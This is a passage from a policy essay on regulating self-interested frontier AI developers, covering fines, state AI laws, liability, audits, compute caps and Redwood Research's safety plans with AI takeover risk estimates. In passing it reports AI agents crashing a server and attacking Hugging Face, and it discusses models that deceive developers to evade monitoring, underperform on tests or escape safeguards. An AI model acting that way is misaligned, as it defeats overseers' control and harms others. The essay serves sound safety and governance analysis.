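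Pettit therefore wanted legislators to design rules first for people who are inclined to comply. He thought they should begin with screens, which affect who holds a position and what options that person has. For example, a court can exclude a juror who is related to the defendant without insulting the other jurors. If penalties or rewards are still necessary, legislators should prefer ones that support people's existing good motives, and public approval and blame can do this. Pettit also wanted harsher penalties held in reserve for knaves.

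Screening works less well for the leaders of private companies. Nobody selects the founder of an AI company the way a court selects jurors, since a founder needs only investors and staff. If power attracts the people who most want to use it, as Brennan and Buchanan feared, screening is more important but also harder, because the most ruthless candidates have the strongest reason to fool the examiner. Restricting leaders' options is more promising, since a rule that no one can release a model alone works whatever their motives are.

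### Starting gently and becoming stricter

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite worked out how a regulator can keep penalties in reserve. They believed that businesses act from mixed motives, so greedy companies will exploit a regulator who only persuades, and one who only punishes will lose the goodwill of responsible companies. They proposed a pyramid of responses. At the bottom, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company to obey. If that fails, she sends a warning, then seeks a fine, then a criminal penalty, and finally suspends or cancels the company's licence. When the company corrects its behaviour, she becomes cooperative again.

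With this approach, the regulator doesn't need to know a company's motives. A responsible company will correct a breach because it wants to, and a selfish one will correct it if it expects the next step to be worse for it than complying. Intermediate steps are essential because a regulator that can only close a company down will rarely dare to do so, and the company knows that. Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that companies would capture the regulator, so they wanted public interest groups to have the same information as the regulator and take part in negotiations.

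An experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach (2003) gives some support to holding penalties back. Each investor gave money to a partner, the experimenters tripled it, and the partner decided how much to return. Some investors could threaten to fine partners who returned too little. Partners returned the least to investors who made the threat and the most to those who could have made it but chose not to. The players were students rather than companies, but the result suggests that a visible power to punish doesn't have to reduce goodwill.

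Responsive regulation works on a selfish company only if the company and the regulator expect to keep dealing with each other and the regulator can detect breaches. Suppose a company could gain $10 million by cheating once, with a 50 percent chance of being caught. If it is caught, strict supervision will cost it $5 million a year. If the company expects to be regulated for another ten years, its expected loss is $25 million, so it obeys. With only three years left, its expected loss is $7.5 million, so it cheats. It also cheats with ten years left if the chance of being caught falls below 20 percent.

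An AI company that expects to become too powerful for any regulator within a few years is in the same position as the company with three years left. Its good record would look the same whether it was cooperating sincerely or only until it no longer had to.

### When nobody can undo the first breach

Responsive regulation also relies on having time to correct a breach. Suppose a regulator deals with ten companies, one of which would exploit her trust. Supervising all of them strictly from the start would cost each of the nine good companies $5 million a year in delays, or $450 million over ten years. Trusting all ten and stopping the bad one after its first breach would be much cheaper if that breach cost the public $100 million, but more than 200 times as expensive as strict supervision if it cost $100 billion. If the first breach killed everyone, the regulator could not correct it at all.

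The regulation scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black objected in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that regulators controlling potentially catastrophic risks may not be able to climb the pyramid step by step and may have to begin near the top. The knave principle therefore seems right for decisions that could cause irreversible harm, such as releasing a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus. Permission should depend on evidence that would satisfy somebody who didn't trust the company at all.

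Most of what a company does isn't like that, and catastrophes often follow smaller failures. A company may miss a reporting deadline, skip a test or briefly lose control of a system before anything irreversible happens. A regulator can respond to these breaches gently at first and more severely if they continue, provided she hears about them. For example, a regulator who knew that OpenAI's agents had crashed one of its servers and had the power to stop the tests could have acted before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

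## Which policies would work on a developer that cares only about itself?

Persuasion and warnings work on a selfish company only if it fears the penalty that comes next. Let p be the chance that a regulator detects and proves a breach, F the penalty, and G what the company gains from the breach. The rule deters the company if

p × F > G.

The European Union's AI Act gives a realistic value for F. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must first find that the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

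For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest possible fine is $1.5 billion. Suppose it would gain $1 billion by skipping a required test and releasing its model sooner. It would then do the test only if the chance of detection were above two-thirds. At 50 percent, the expected fine is $750 million, so the company skips the test, but at 70 percent the expected fine rises to $1.05 billion, which is more than it would gain.

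The Commission might not impose the largest fine, since it has to consider how serious the breach was and keep the penalty proportionate. A company that expects to pay half the maximum will skip the test even if detection is certain. G also depends on how close the race is. A month's delay does little harm to a company whose rivals are a year behind, but a company may lose its market to a rival that is about to release something better, so the same fine deters least in a close race.

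Three American states have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. All three laws cover models whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties apply only to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million. The table draws on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) and, for private lawsuits, on another law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

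| | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | 1 January 2027 |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
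| Yearly outside audit | No | Yes | No |
| Private lawsuits under the law | Employees can sue over retaliation | None | None |

A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million every ten and a half minutes. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that SB 53 originally had a maximum fine of $10 million, but even that would hardly matter to a company that gains $1 billion from a breach. Fines this small may even make a breach seem like something a company can buy, as lateness perhaps seemed to the parents in Haifa. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The unit should raise p, but with F this low, even certain detection wouldn't deter a company that could gain $1 billion.

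### A company can't pay more than it owns

Lawsuits can threaten a company with much larger losses. If courts had made the selfish company in the safeguard example pay for everyone's losses, the $50 million safeguard would have saved it an expected $1.02 billion instead of $20 million, and it would have bought the safeguard. Legislators wouldn't need to know which safeguards work, because the company would have a selfish reason to find out.

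But the company might not be able to pay. Economists call this the *judgment-proof problem*, which Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. Suppose a company worth $30 billion could spend $50 million to reduce the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The safeguard would save the world $10 billion in expectation. The company can lose only the $30 billion it has, so it expects to save just $30 million and doesn't buy the safeguard. It can weaken its incentive further by putting its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets, or by paying out its profits to shareholders before anyone sues. Nobody could sue at all after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

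The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a company causes a smaller accident while also risking a catastrophe too large for it to pay for, he wants courts to award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's losses.

For example, suppose a company worth $200 billion releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 million of harm and a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion, but the company expects to pay only $20 million of it, because it can't pay more than $200 billion. That leaves $980 million of expected harm that no court could collect after the catastrophe. If a court would add $98 billion in punitive damages after the smaller accident, the company's expected liability would rise by the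 missing $980 million.

This works only if smaller warning accidents are much more likely than catastrophes. If a warning accident had a 0.1 percent chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $980 billion, which the company couldn't pay. A selfish company might also find a cheap way to prevent warning accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. And a court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had never happened, after hearing the company's experts argue that the risk was negligible.

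American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards should exceed a single-digit multiple of the actual harm. The award in the example is 980 times the harm. Weil's proposal would probably need new legislation, and the Supreme Court might also have to change its position.

Weil also favours compulsory insurance, which would make companies pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. If a law required $100 billion of cover, a safeguard that cut the yearly chance of a total loss by one percentage point should reduce the premium by about $1 billion a year. The insurer would have its own reasons to inspect the company, but a selfish company would try to hide bad test results or buy its cover from an insurer it owned. No insurer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe, so insurance would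 raise the limit on what a company can lose but not remove it.

### Reports and whistleblowers

Regulators, plaintiffs and insurers need to know what a company has done. The state laws make large developers publish a safety framework. Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own framework faces a fine, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) explains, so promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable. A selfish company can respond by promising less, as OpenAI did in its Frontier Governance Framework.

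The laws' definitions of a reportable incident also leave out many useful warnings. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, that can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents crashed one of its servers on 4 July 2026, so a law like the Illinois one probably wouldn't have required the company to report the crash unless the agents had deceived it in this way.

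Illinois and New York will also receive summaries, normally every quarter, of companies' assessments of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries might reveal a problem before it causes an incident, but companies write the assessments themselves.

Employees often know more than regulators and can raise p a great deal. Suppose 50 people know that the company skipped the test, and each independently has a 3 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 78 percent, high enough for a $1.5 billion fine to deter the company. If only ten people know, the chance is 26 percent, and the company skips the test. A selfish company will therefore try to limit how many people see the evidence, and pay those who do in shares that would lose value in a scandal.

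SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may not qualify. The legislature removed protections for contractors from the bill, which gives companies a reason to hand sensitive work to them. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue, but according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight, they can win only injunctions and attorneys' fees. Those remedies would do little for someone in Kokotajlo's position, with $2 million in shares at stake.

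Whistleblower rewards would appeal to selfish employees as well as principled ones. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in large cases. At those rates, a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 from a $1 million fine in California, but at least $150 million from the largest EU fine in the example. Large fines can therefore deter a company in two ways: they raise F, and they give more people a reason to report violations, which raises p.

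### Who pays the auditor?

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, show the auditor unredacted documents and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result.

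But the company still chooses its auditor. Suppose an auditor makes $5 million a year in profit from the company and hopes to keep the work for ten years. Reporting a serious breach might cost it $50 million in future profit, even if both sides obeyed the rule on payment.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the pollution standard, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers introduced these changes together, so it is hard to tell how much each one mattered. A legislature could copy the whole arrangement by charging AI companies a fee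 and letting a regulator assign the auditors.

California has chosen a voluntary system instead. *SB 813*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state to set up a system by 2028 for certifying independent verification organisations that assess AI risks, according to the text on GovBuddy. He also signed a bill creating a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire a verifier, and a verifier can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as evidence but doesn't settle the case. A selfish company will therefore buy an audit only when it expects a good result that would help it in court.

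Auditors may also depend on companies for things other than money. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. An evaluator that can't afford to investigate without the company's help has some reason to stay on good terms with it.

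Even an honest auditor can only check what the law requires it to check. In Illinois, auditors check whether a company complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass. New York's new evaluation centre at Binghamton University has a wider role, which includes testing AI systems and helping the state review companies' frameworks. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the centre has $55 million in donations and capital, so it shouldn't depend on audit fees from the companies.

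### Permission before release

A licensing law would require a company to convince a regulator that a model is safe before training or releasing it. The company would lose money until it produced good evidence, whereas a system of fines lets it profit while the regulator finds and proves a breach. If early release is worth $1 billion, a selfish company would pay almost that much for tests that won approval in time. Regulators would also immediately notice an unlicensed public release.

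The company could avoid needing a licence for public releases by using a dangerous model only for its own research. It could also run many tests and submit only the favourable results, or argue that its model fell outside the legal definition. On the last tactic, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on AI that could lead to extinction would be too vague to stop anyone in time, and that companies could work around civil fines imposed after the fact. It recommends clear thresholds for dangerous precursors, as in nuclear treaties, and strict liability, which applies even if a company was careful and meant no harm.

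Clear thresholds also have a drawback, because a selfish company can go right up to them. If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, the company can use 9.9 × 10²⁵. A regulator could use the threshold only to decide who must apply for a licence, set it low enough to cover models that are probably harmless, and use her judgement to choose which applications to approve.

None of the state laws requires a licence in this sense. From January 2027, Illinois will forbid large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but a company can meet this requirement by filing a form and paying a fee. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a federal review of new frontier models, but the review is voluntary.

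### Limits on computing power

A company can hide a bad test result more easily than it can hide a data centre. In *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that modern states could find and monitor all the places that make or use large numbers of AI chips. Only a few firms can make the chips, and some steps in the process depend on a single company. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that governments already regulate the factories that make Xanax, and that there are fewer chip factories, owned by bigger companies.

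Unlike a fine, a limit on chips works almost regardless of a company's motives, because a company without enough chips can't train the model, however much it would gain. Keep the Future Human compares computing power with enriched uranium, which is also scarce and hard to produce, but notes that chips have the advantage that they can contain their own security features. Many phones already block unapproved operating systems, and a similar feature might let a regulator disable AI chips whose owners broke the rules.

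Smuggling is the obvious way around such limits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. A company can also divide its training into stages so that no single stage exceeds the limit. The Illinois law addresses this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the 10²⁶ operations.

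Better algorithms are harder to deal with. If they halve the computing power that a given capability needs each year, after three years a company that stays under a cap of 10²⁶ operations can build something that would have taken 8 × 10²⁶ at the start. To examine whether a cap would also slow the search for better algorithms, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 improvements used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computing power each had taken to develop. Even strict caps would have allowed about half of them, so he concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow this kind of progress much. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap, which would gradually extend it to more ordinary computers.

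The physicist Steven Koonin doubts that governments can enforce any limits on frontier development. Koonin (2026) argues that AI is fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses because limits on it are harder to verify. He has a point, because inspectors can count chips without knowing what they are being used for, and a developer can use the same data centre to serve customers one day and train a dangerous model the next. A cap on the total number of chips avoids this problem, but it restricts a great deal of harmless work.

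*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers rules about capability. More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. AI Futures Project interprets pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction.

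Some selfish developers might welcome such a rule. The healthy 40-year-old who would do best to wait for a safer launch can wait without falling behind if the law makes his rivals wait too. A leader who expects to win soon would resist it. He could also train his model to do badly on the official tests, so a regulator would need to monitor computing power as well.

### Sharing the winnings

In 2020 O'Keefe, Leung, Dafoe and three colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which a company promises to donate part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1 percent of the world's economic output. They hoped companies would sign while such profits were still unlikely.

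Signing early can suit a selfish company. Suppose it sees a 0.05 percent chance of earning $1 trillion above the threshold in ten years and promises to give away a fifth of that. The promise costs it $100 million in expectation, or about $39 million today at a 10 percent discount rate, and it may gain more than that in goodwill. But if the windfall arrives, it will owe $200 billion and have a strong incentive to avoid paying. It could keep its recorded profits low by spending the money on new data centres, or move the profits to a company that never signed. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns, which had a similar purpose, didn't last.

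Making the winner share the prize with the losers might reduce racing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two hostile teams that know each other's capability have a 42 percent risk of disaster. If the winner had to give a third of the prize to the loser, losing would be worth half as much as winning, which would lower enmity from 1 to 0.5 and the risk of disaster to 23 percent. The Windfall Clause, however, would give the money to humanity at large, so a rival's executives would gain little from losing, and the clause would do more to spread the benefits of AI than to make the race safer.

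### What if the government isn't honest?

Someone has to enforce these policies, and a selfish company may find it cheaper to influence the enforcer than to obey. Licensing and chip limits depend most on an honest government. A president who controlled them could approve his friends' models, refuse his critics' and take the best chips for himself. Lawsuits depend less on the president, because victims can sue without his permission. Published frameworks can help journalists and investors even if regulators ignore them.

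The state laws are fairly vulnerable in this respect. In Illinois and New York, only the attorney general can bring a case under the law, so an attorney general friendly to the developer can choose not to enforce it. The federal government might also override the states. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a three-year ban on such state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States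 Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

Having several enforcers gives some protection against one failing to act. If three state attorneys general each have a 50 percent chance of acting against a serious breach, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is 87.5 percent. If only a single, equally reliable federal agency may act, the chance is 50 percent. But no state can control the supply of chips, so a limit on computing power needs national governments that are willing to enforce it. Critics in both American parties already complain about how the Trump administration has policed chip sales to China.

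### The power to forbid

Yudkowsky and Soares think governments should stop looking for terms that AI companies will accept. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, also part of the supplement, they argue that a plan is worthless if it fails when Sam Altman or the head of Google refuses. They expect the companies to object loudly to good plans. They also doubt that Altman could stop the race if he wanted to, since OpenAI and Microsoft might replace him, and other developers would continue if OpenAI closed.

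They want governments to work together to halt the race to superintelligence, and to take advice from experts on chips and data centres rather than from the companies. They say that most leading AI executives, as of 2025, didn't seem honest enough to make deals with. They make a cautious exception for Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who they say has kept his word in their dealings. Much of this comes from private conversations, so outsiders can't easily check it. But a law that binds every company doesn't require judging any executive's honesty.

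According to the deterrence formula, penalties fail when the prize is large enough. Suppose a company worth $500 billion believes that defying the law would give it an extra 10 percent chance of winning $10 trillion. The expected gain is $1 trillion, so even the certain loss of everything it owns wouldn't deter it. Prison might frighten its chief executive more than a fine, but not if he expects to become too powerful for any court to punish. In that case a government has to be able to stop the project physically, for example by cutting off its chips or electricity.

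The European Commission has part of this power. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the request can cover only offering the model on the European market, not training it, and the fine for refusing is the same one under Article 101, at most 3 percent of turnover.

Incentives remain useful even when nothing deters the person in charge, because he needs other people's help. A chip supplier, a power company or an engineer won't receive a trillion-dollar prize, and may refuse to help if doing so risks a heavy fine or prison. A ban can therefore work by deterring them. This will become harder if AI systems take over the engineers' work, because he will then need fewer people.

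Most breaches also offer much smaller gains. A large enough fine will deter a company from skipping a test to gain $1 billion, and audits and whistleblowers can give a government the evidence it needs to decide when to forbid something. Yudkowsky and Soares give such measures little weight because they are almost certain that superintelligence would kill everyone. Someone who thinks the danger is smaller has more reason to value a fine that prevents only some accidents. That person should still want governments to be able to stop a training run before it finishes, because the company can copy a finished model within hours, and inspectors would then have to find every copy.

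## How should safety research be planned for a developer that will not try hard?

Laws and fines make carelessness more expensive for a company. Researchers can influence the same decision by lowering the cost of safeguards. In the safeguard example, a company with no concern for strangers won't spend $50 million on a safeguard that saves it only $20 million. If researchers find a version that works equally well for $15 million, the company will buy it without any change in the law or its values.

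Buck Shlegeris leads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that looks for ways to limit the harm a misaligned AI could do. He worries that too much safety planning is meant for a responsible developer with a substantial lead. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), he instead considers what a few worried employees could achieve at a company that is in a hurry and doesn't much care about safety.

### Ten people in a careless company

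Shlegeris sorts developers' situations into four regimes. In the "safety case" regime, a developer is so careful that the world would face very little risk if every developer were as careful. He takes this to mean that its AI systems have less than a 1 percent chance of escaping in their first year of use, and less than 5 percent even if they try fairly hard to defeat the safeguards. He doubts that competition will let developers meet this standard. A "rushed reasonable developer" worries about the same dangers but has no time to be thorough. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it. In an "existential war", a developer considers losing to its enemy as bad as an AI takeover. *Racing to the Precipice* represents this as an enmity of 1.

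His ten people work for a rushed unreasonable developer, which mentions the risks of AI now and then but doesn't take misalignment very seriously. The ten can start projects without asking permission, as people often can at a start-up, but they have few allies, and he sometimes imagines them having 3 percent of the company's computing power. They keep their jobs only as long as the company finds it easier to put up with them than to fire them. Their safety measures therefore have to need few resources and hardly slow anyone else down, because colleagues will undo whatever gets in the way. The ten can still use complicated methods if only their own team has to deal with the complications.

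With this limited freedom, they can collect evidence of danger to persuade the company to do more. They can also install safeguards and do alignment research in the hope of producing an AI that people can trust with important decisions. Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the company's risk substantially.

Many more people outside such a company than inside it worry about catastrophe, so he wants outsiders to produce research that the ten can use. How insiders and outsiders should divide the work depends on which company is ahead. If a careless company leads, more responsible companies should perhaps put less effort into securing their own models and more into methods the leader can adopt. If careless and careful companies are equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a disaster at their own company and leave research that benefits everyone to people at the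 careful companies.

### How much could the ten get done?

In the discussion of *Ten people on the inside*, one commenter drew on experience at Google to argue that almost every useful measure affects other people's work. Large companies' systems are complicated, and the ten would have to interrupt the people who run a system even to find out how it works. The commenter made an exception for checking afterwards how staff have used AI systems inside the company, which would slow people down only a little. Another commenter pointed out that busy engineers move on as soon as something works, so anyone who wants to change it must offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. A reply held that Google's systems are more complicated than most.

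They also disagreed about how much computing power the safety researchers would get. Ten people in a company with 1,000 researchers might expect 1 percent. The participant who had persuaded Shlegeris to go up to 3 percent thought the ten could get more than their share, because some of their projects would appeal to the company for other reasons. The commenter with experience at Google guessed 0.3 percent, because the company would think the ten's work less useful than everyone else's. At a company that spends $20 billion a year on computing, 3 percent is $600 million and 0.3 percent is $60 million. Another commenter thought 3 percent was probably more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, and that a careless company would be unlikely to give so much to people working on a topic it didn't care about.

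The lower figure weakens the plan less than one might expect, because the plan's proposer believed that 0.3 percent was enough for useful safety work. Cooperation from colleagues matters more than the exact figure. The same commenter doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much, and someone who replied agreed that some of the ten would need a talent for office politics, which is rare among safety researchers.

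A company could also make the ten's task impossible. It might keep its teams so separate that the ten never learn about the riskiest projects, although one participant observed that information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people. It might decide that people who worry about misalignment always cause trouble, and stop hiring them. If AI systems can do most of the work, its leaders might develop their most powerful model in secret with a small trusted group. Leaders planning to seize power would have a particular reason to do this, so the ten are least likely to help at the worst companies.

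For an employer that is merely selfish, one commenter made the more promising suggestion of choosing safety measures that also improve the product. One example is making a chatbot harder to trick into ignoring its rules. But a company would probably have paid for many of these measures anyway, because its customers want them.

### Should worried employees stay?

If ten people are much better than none, a resignation can do a lot of harm. Suppose each worried employee independently has a 10 percent chance of preventing a certain disaster. The first adds 10 percentage points to the chance that somebody prevents it, the tenth raises that chance from 61 to 65 percent, and the hundredth adds almost nothing. Shlegeris reasons similarly and usually advises people not to leave a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. He doesn't apply the argument to Anthropic, where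 he thinks many people will try to put reasonable safeguards in place with or without one more colleague.

He has talked to many people who left AI companies because they found them too careless. He says most of them disliked working there and thought their research would go better elsewhere, and weren't leaving in protest. Another participant counted about six people who had criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. One former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but its safety policies were not. This person thought many of the policies that safety advocates had demanded were useful mainly as costly signals.

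People who leave also know more about the company than outsiders do. If several capable researchers conclude that they can't make its models safer, that is evidence that ten others wouldn't manage it either. The evidence is imperfect because people who leave over poor performance may cite safety instead, which is a more flattering reason.

Staying is most valuable when the employer believes the employee might leave. OpenAI reportedly dropped a plan to play world powers against one another because employees talked of quitting. Employees who would stay whatever the company does don't have this leverage, and neither do those the company would be glad to lose. A leading model builder with doubts may therefore have more influence than all ten of Shlegeris's safety researchers, since the company might be relieved if the researchers left.

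### How much safety will a developer buy?

Shlegeris sets out the theory behind this approach in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*. In the model, a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that reduce risk the most within that limit. A safety advocate can either invent measures that reduce risk more for the same loss of usefulness, or persuade the developer to accept a larger loss.

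Suppose a company will accept a 5 percent slowdown and can choose among three measures whose effects add up.

| Measure | Slowdown | Cut in the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 4 points |
| Second | 3% | 3 points |
| Third | 10% | 6 points |

The company chooses the first two and cuts its risk by 7 percentage points. If researchers reduce the third measure's slowdown from 10 percent to 3 percent, the company can combine it with the first and cut the risk by 10 points. The company would also achieve that 10-point cut without new research if somebody persuaded it to accept a 12 percent slowdown.

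The model works well for a reasonable developer in a hurry. It can also work for a careless one if employees who understand the risks can demand concessions up to some total burden on the company and choose the concessions themselves. The model is misleading when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs. If poorly informed staff are angry, the company will take the least burdensome steps that calm them. An outside assessor has to concentrate on dangers that the audience will find convincing. Legislators have to pick measures in advance, preferably ones an inspector can check, while companies lobby to weaken them.

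In the example, suppose the public demands a conspicuous measure that slows the company by 4 percent and cuts the risk by half a point. If the company adopts it, only 1 percent remains of the 5 percent slowdown it will accept, which isn't enough for any of the other measures. The successful campaign then leaves the company more dangerous than it would have been if it had used the 5 percent on more effective measures.

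Shlegeris doesn't expect a law that limits the total risk and lets companies decide how to meet the limit, though such a law might avoid this problem. He thinks companies will impose something like a 10 or 20 percent risk of AI takeover each year, and that a government that believed this would do something far more drastic than argue about whether to allow 10 percent or 20. If a company gave a regulator an assessment that put its risk below a legal limit, Shlegeris would almost certainly conclude that the assessment was wrong.

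So he recommends choosing some demands by how easily a company can be made to meet them, which depends on whether people understand them, who likes them and whether outsiders can check the result. He also favours techniques that still work when the company applying them isn't sincere. This is good advice because a self-interested developer will settle for looking safe if that costs less than being safe.

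### Plans for different amounts of political will

Shlegeris's colleague Ryan Greenblatt places the ten-person scenario within a wider range in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He orders plans by the political will they require, which largely determines how much time there is for safety work, and estimates the chance of AI takeover under each. The estimates are his own judgements and don't come from a statistical model.

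| Plan | Political will | Time for safety work | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 7% |
| B | The US government secures a lead for safety work | 1–3 years | Between A and D |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months | Between A and D |
| D | A small team inside the company, with limited computing power | Little or none | About 45% |
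| E | Hardly anyone is trying | None | 75% |

Greenblatt thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, because of how likely each situation is and how dangerous it would be. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt worked on, recommends Plan A but doesn't predict it, and describes how the United States and China could use it to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the Japanese site Timewell, *AI 2040* gives Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance and lists Plan D as the most likely path, at 25 to 50 percent.

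If Plan A has a 10 percent chance of happening and Plan D a 40 percent chance, Plan A contributes 0.7 percentage points to the total risk of takeover and Plan D contributes 18. Research that cuts the risk within a plan by a tenth would then lower the total by 0.07 points if it helps only in Plan A, and by 1.8 points if it helps only in Plan D. People following Plan A would also have ten years to do the research themselves. In Plan E, hardly anyone inside the company would use the research, so the priority there is to create more political will.

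By the same estimates, a campaign that shifted five percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total risk by 1.9 points, slightly more than the research would. Greenblatt has since raised his estimate of the risk under Plan A to about 19 percent, which reduces the benefit to 1.3 points. The choice between research and campaigning depends on which change is easier to bring about, which his estimates don't cover.

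Plan C requires a developer willing to make large sacrifices. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises advice by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. They assume its leaders would slow down for several months but still accept a large risk of takeover to improve their chances of winning. They think takeover is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their advice, and they expect real companies to be much less reasonable.

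Greenblatt and Larsen also consider whether the responsible leader should stop building more capable systems and let a rival overtake it. It could then devote everything to safety research and give the results to the rival. Such a large sacrifice would also signal to governments that the danger is real. The rival might not apply the research properly, though they warn that a leader would find this convenient to believe. They think chief executives are very unlikely to choose this course. If one did, the research would still have to produce safety methods that don't slow the rival down much, because a company that is racing hard will ignore those that do.

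### Plans that survive a failed assumption

A plan can also fail because it depends on too many conditions. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* lists eight that Google's April 2025 safety plan requires, and argues that the plan fails if any one of them does not hold. If the conditions are independent and each has a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 43 percent. At 80 percent each, it is 17 percent.

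The post recommends combining plans that rely on different conditions. If three independent plans each have a 43 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 81 percent. Google's plan already has some of this breadth, because it aims both to keep its models from pursuing the wrong goals and to limit the harm if they do.

But the plans have to be independent of the company's motives as well as of each other's technical assumptions. Google has to carry out both of its lines of defence, so both may fail if its managers decide that safety takes too long. Suppose the three plans above also need a chief executive to accept a delay, and there is a 30 percent chance that he will. The chance of success falls from 81 to 24 percent, and a fourth plan that needs his consent can't raise it above 30 percent. A plan that works without him, such as a law that outsiders can enforce,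 adds more protection even if its own chance of success is fairly low.

This is a good reason to support both the ten people and government action. In the broadest plan identified in the post, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher consider four possible futures and prefer one in which governments build the ability to halt AI development and then use it. According to the post, that path depends on the fewest conditions, but one of them is that governments act, and the ten people are useful mostly when governments don't.

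### Does cheap safety keep a reckless company going?

The main worry about this work is that it may help a careless company continue. Fewer small accidents mean fewer warnings. The company can also point to its safety team when legislators or recruits have doubts. Binder also warned that a developer who feels safer may launch sooner.

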